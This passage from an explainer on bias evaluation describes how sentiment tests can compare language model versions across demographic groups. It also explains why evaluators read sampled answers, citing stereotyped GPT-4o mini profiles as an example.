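Despite these flaws, a sentiment test is worth keeping as a first check because it is easy to run and can reveal a model that is openly hostile to a group. More answers are also easy to generate. With 10,000 per group instead of 42, the margin of error in Guidetti and Ryan's comparison would fall from 0.21 to about 0.014, though the test would also need far more than 14 questions.

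The test is more useful for comparing versions of one model than for judging a single version. Roughly,

observed gap = gap in the answers + gap added by the labelling model

Suppose the labelling model adds 6 percentage points to the gap in negative answers between two groups. If the observed gap rises from 8 points in one version of the tested model to 15 in the next, the real gap has risen from 2 to 9. The developer can detect this 7-point rise without knowing how much the labelling model adds, as long as the prompts and the labelling errors stay the same. A new version with a very different writing style could change the errors, so people should read a sample of its answers before anyone retrains the tested model.

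Evaluators should read some of the answers even when the sentiment gap between groups is zero. GPT-4o mini's Hispanic and Asian profiles had equal sentiment scores, but a person who read twenty of the Asian profiles would have noticed how many described software engineers.
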